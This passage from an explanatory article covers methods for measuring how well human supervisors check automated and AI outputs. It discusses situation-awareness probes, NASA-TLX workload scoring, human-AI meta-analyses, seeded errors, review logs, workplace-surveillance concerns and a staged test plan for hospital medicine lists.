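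Anyone who plants an error must also make sure it cannot take effect. The airport's software only changes a picture, but a hospital would have to keep a medicine list with a planted error from being released, even if the pharmacist approved it.

### Simulators and questionnaires

Researchers can't make an engine fail on a passenger flight, so they test how pilots handle that kind of fault in a simulator. They commonly measure what the supervisor knows, how hard the work feels and what she does.

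The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the 1980s to measure what a supervisor knows about the situation. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions. An air traffic controller might have to say which aircraft are climbing, whether any two are too close, and which will need an instruction next. These questions cover the three parts of situation awareness, and the experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's records. A controller who knows every aircraft's altitude but cannot predict what will happen next needs different help from one who has not been looking at the screen.

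SAGAT tests only what the experimenter thought to ask and what people can remember. A pilot who knows where to look up the fuel level may score badly when the display is blank. Awareness also doesn't guarantee action. Some drivers on Volvo's test track hit an object they were looking at, though they could presumably have told an experimenter where it was.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding people find a task. Afterwards, they rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how badly they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. In the original version they also compare the six scales in pairs, which makes 15 comparisons, and each scale's weight is the number of times they choose it as the more important source of workload. Take a supervisor with these answers:

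| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |

Her workload score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the ratings, which would give 52. Either way, a low score could come from a well-designed screen or from a supervisor who has stopped checking. The scale is therefore most useful for choosing between two designs when people catch the same number of faults with each.

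A takeover trial directly measures what people do, including how soon they respond, how hard they brake and whether they crash. But people respond faster once they have already taken over in the same experiment, so the first failure is the most informative and a good trial needs many people. Even if 30 people each cope with one surprise failure, the 3/n rule implies that up to 10% of people could still fail to cope. The trial also has to reproduce all the fault's other effects, such as the alarms that were missing from Boeing's test of the 737 MAX.

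### People, AI and both together

Many experiments have made the three-way comparison, although they usually measured accuracy rather than harm. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

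On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. Experiments that used the same design for different tasks show the contrast in accuracy:

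| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, asking people to check a machine that outperforms them (Bainbridge's most serious irony) will tend to make the results less accurate than the machine's own.

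Combinations of people and AI also did worse in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) than in tasks where they created something (g = 0.19, although the true value could be zero). Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Results in those experiments were better on average, but there were too few experiments to rule out chance.

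These experiments are imperfect evidence about supervision. Most counted every error equally, but a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. Many participants were students or online workers with little practice. The standard is also demanding, because the researchers compared each combination with whichever performer had done best, and luck will sometimes have helped that performer.

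*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find studies of generative AI and extract their results. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most studies didn't test the AI by itself. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so it doesn't show that the losses have grown.

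In the newer studies, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results. So were explanations, at least compared with people working alone, which the earlier analysis had not found. Neither pattern shows cause and effect. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong, but reproducing the 2024 pattern by accident would take many errors.

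### Equal accuracy can hide different errors

Two supervisors can also be equally accurate but cause different amounts of harm. Suppose each judges 50 faulty and 50 sound outputs. The first approves 9 faulty outputs and refuses 1 sound one, while the second approves 1 faulty output and refuses 9 sound ones, so both are 90% accurate. If approving a faulty output costs $1,000 and refusing a sound one costs $10, the first supervisor's errors cost $9,010 and the second's cost $1,090.

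In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (March 2026), Benk and Miller tested how AI advice affects this balance. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people had no help, others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further information, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

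The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. But every group that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people without AI. In a police investigation, the same shift would produce more false accusations and fewer missed culprits. The group with tools alone had roughly the same criterion as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

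Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller call these participants experts, although they were members of the public, so the result may not hold for professionals. "Bias" is also a loaded word for the shift, because people without AI were reluctant to report a theme, with a criterion of about 1.2, and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of error is. The experiment shows that a new screen can change which errors a supervisor makes while her accuracy looks unchanged.

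### Evidence from daily work

An organisation can learn something about how well supervision works from its logs, without planting errors. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a 5-line change to a program and 45 seconds on a 500-line change is probably not reading the long one. Comparing her times on easy and hard cases is more useful than looking at her average time, but it requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on her, such as length or how often experienced colleagues disagree about similar cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the typical review time with the time available, and tracking how often supervisors disagree with the machine when they record their own judgement first.

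A drop in disagreement can also reveal fatigue. If a supervisor refuses 12 of 300 outputs early in her shift and 3 of 300 at the end, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The hardest cases might arrive early, so the system should send her outputs in random order. Even then, she may be raising fewer false alarms rather than missing more faults, and only seeded errors or a second check can show which. The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of inspection at a time to prevent such a decline, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over a session.

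Errors found after approval are a more direct measure of whether supervision works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track a sample of outputs and record what kind of human review each had, how much AI helped with the review, which defects emerged, how severe they were and how long each took to find. Without the time to discovery, recent outputs will tend to look better than older ones because their faults have had less time to surface.

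*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends collecting near-miss reports and analysing, after each failure, whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome. The number of reports, like the number of complaints, can change when the number of errors has not, so the content of the reports is more useful than the count. Ten reports of the same misleading green tick are a good reason to change the screen, even if nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

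Introducing a system in stages makes before-and-after figures more trustworthy. A hospital with eight wards could bring in the system on two wards a month, in random order, so that wards with and without it go through the same flu season and staff shortages. The Polish colonoscopy study could not separate the effects of such events from the effect of AI. Detecting a change in rare harms still takes a large sample. The hospital would need about 47,000 lists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one serious error per 1,000 lists to one per 2,000, and more if wards differ widely. The MASAI trial needed over 100,000 women for a similar reason.

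### Surveillance and targets

Timing every decision and planting errors to test whether supervisors notice them is workplace surveillance, and supervisors have good reasons to dislike it. The logs could show how often someone takes a break or slows down after sleeping badly, and an employer who collects them to improve safety may later use them to choose whom to dismiss. Staff who expect this may hide mistakes they would otherwise report.

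The scores may also be too unreliable to judge individuals fairly. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a threshold must retrain, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for such decisions. In the last six months of their data, reaching that level would have required 324 images per screener, but 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

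A company that measures nothing can still blame the supervisor after an accident. Records showing that a whole team catches 20% of errors when each person has 12 seconds per output would help her show that the job was impossible. An employer can get most of this benefit by telling staff that it plants errors, publishing results by team, and showing individual scores only to the person concerned. However, cases like the Tempe crash, where the supervisor was watching television, justify monitoring individuals more closely.

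A measure that becomes a target can lose its value even if nobody cheats. Supervisors whose bonus depends on the hit rate can refuse everything, though counting false alarms as well removes the reward for doing so. Those who must meet a minimum review time can leave the window open without reviewing anything. Screeners might learn to spot the odd angles of fictional guns rather than guns themselves. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates rose over the four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from repeated images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90% and continuing covert tests.

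### A test plan

The following plan is a synthesis. It combines methods from aviation, medicine and software, and nobody appears to have tested the combination. For the hospital's medicine lists, the steps would be:

1. Before the system arrives, independent experts check a random sample of the lists that pharmacists write and grade any errors by severity. Managers write down what results would make them adopt, change or abandon the new arrangement.
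2. For several weeks the system drafts lists that nobody uses. The experts compare them with the pharmacists' lists for the same patients, which shows who is better at which kinds of case.
3. In a training copy of the software, pharmacists face the scenarios from the hazard analysis, including the out-of-date kidney test on a day with 40 other warnings. The hospital picks the screen with which they catch the most faults at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and uses workload ratings to choose between screens that do equally well.
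4. Wards start using the system in random order. The hospital keeps every draft and every released list, and the experts judge a sample of both without knowing which is which. A random share of patients still get a list from a pharmacist who has not seen a draft.
5. Over the following months, the hospital plants about 250 errors across the whole team, including missing medicines, and the software blocks their release. Managers see the team's hit and false-alarm rates together. Seeding continues at a steady rate, because stopping it would probably lower detection.
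6. Staff record errors that surface after discharge, with their severity, the time to discovery and what the pharmacist could see when she approved the list. After each major update, the hospital repeats the training scenarios and checks whether the planted errors still resemble the real ones.
7. If the released lists are no safer than the drafts, the hospital stops counting the pharmacist's review as a safeguard. It then gives her more time or better information and tests again, adds automatic checks, or goes back to having pharmacists write the lists.
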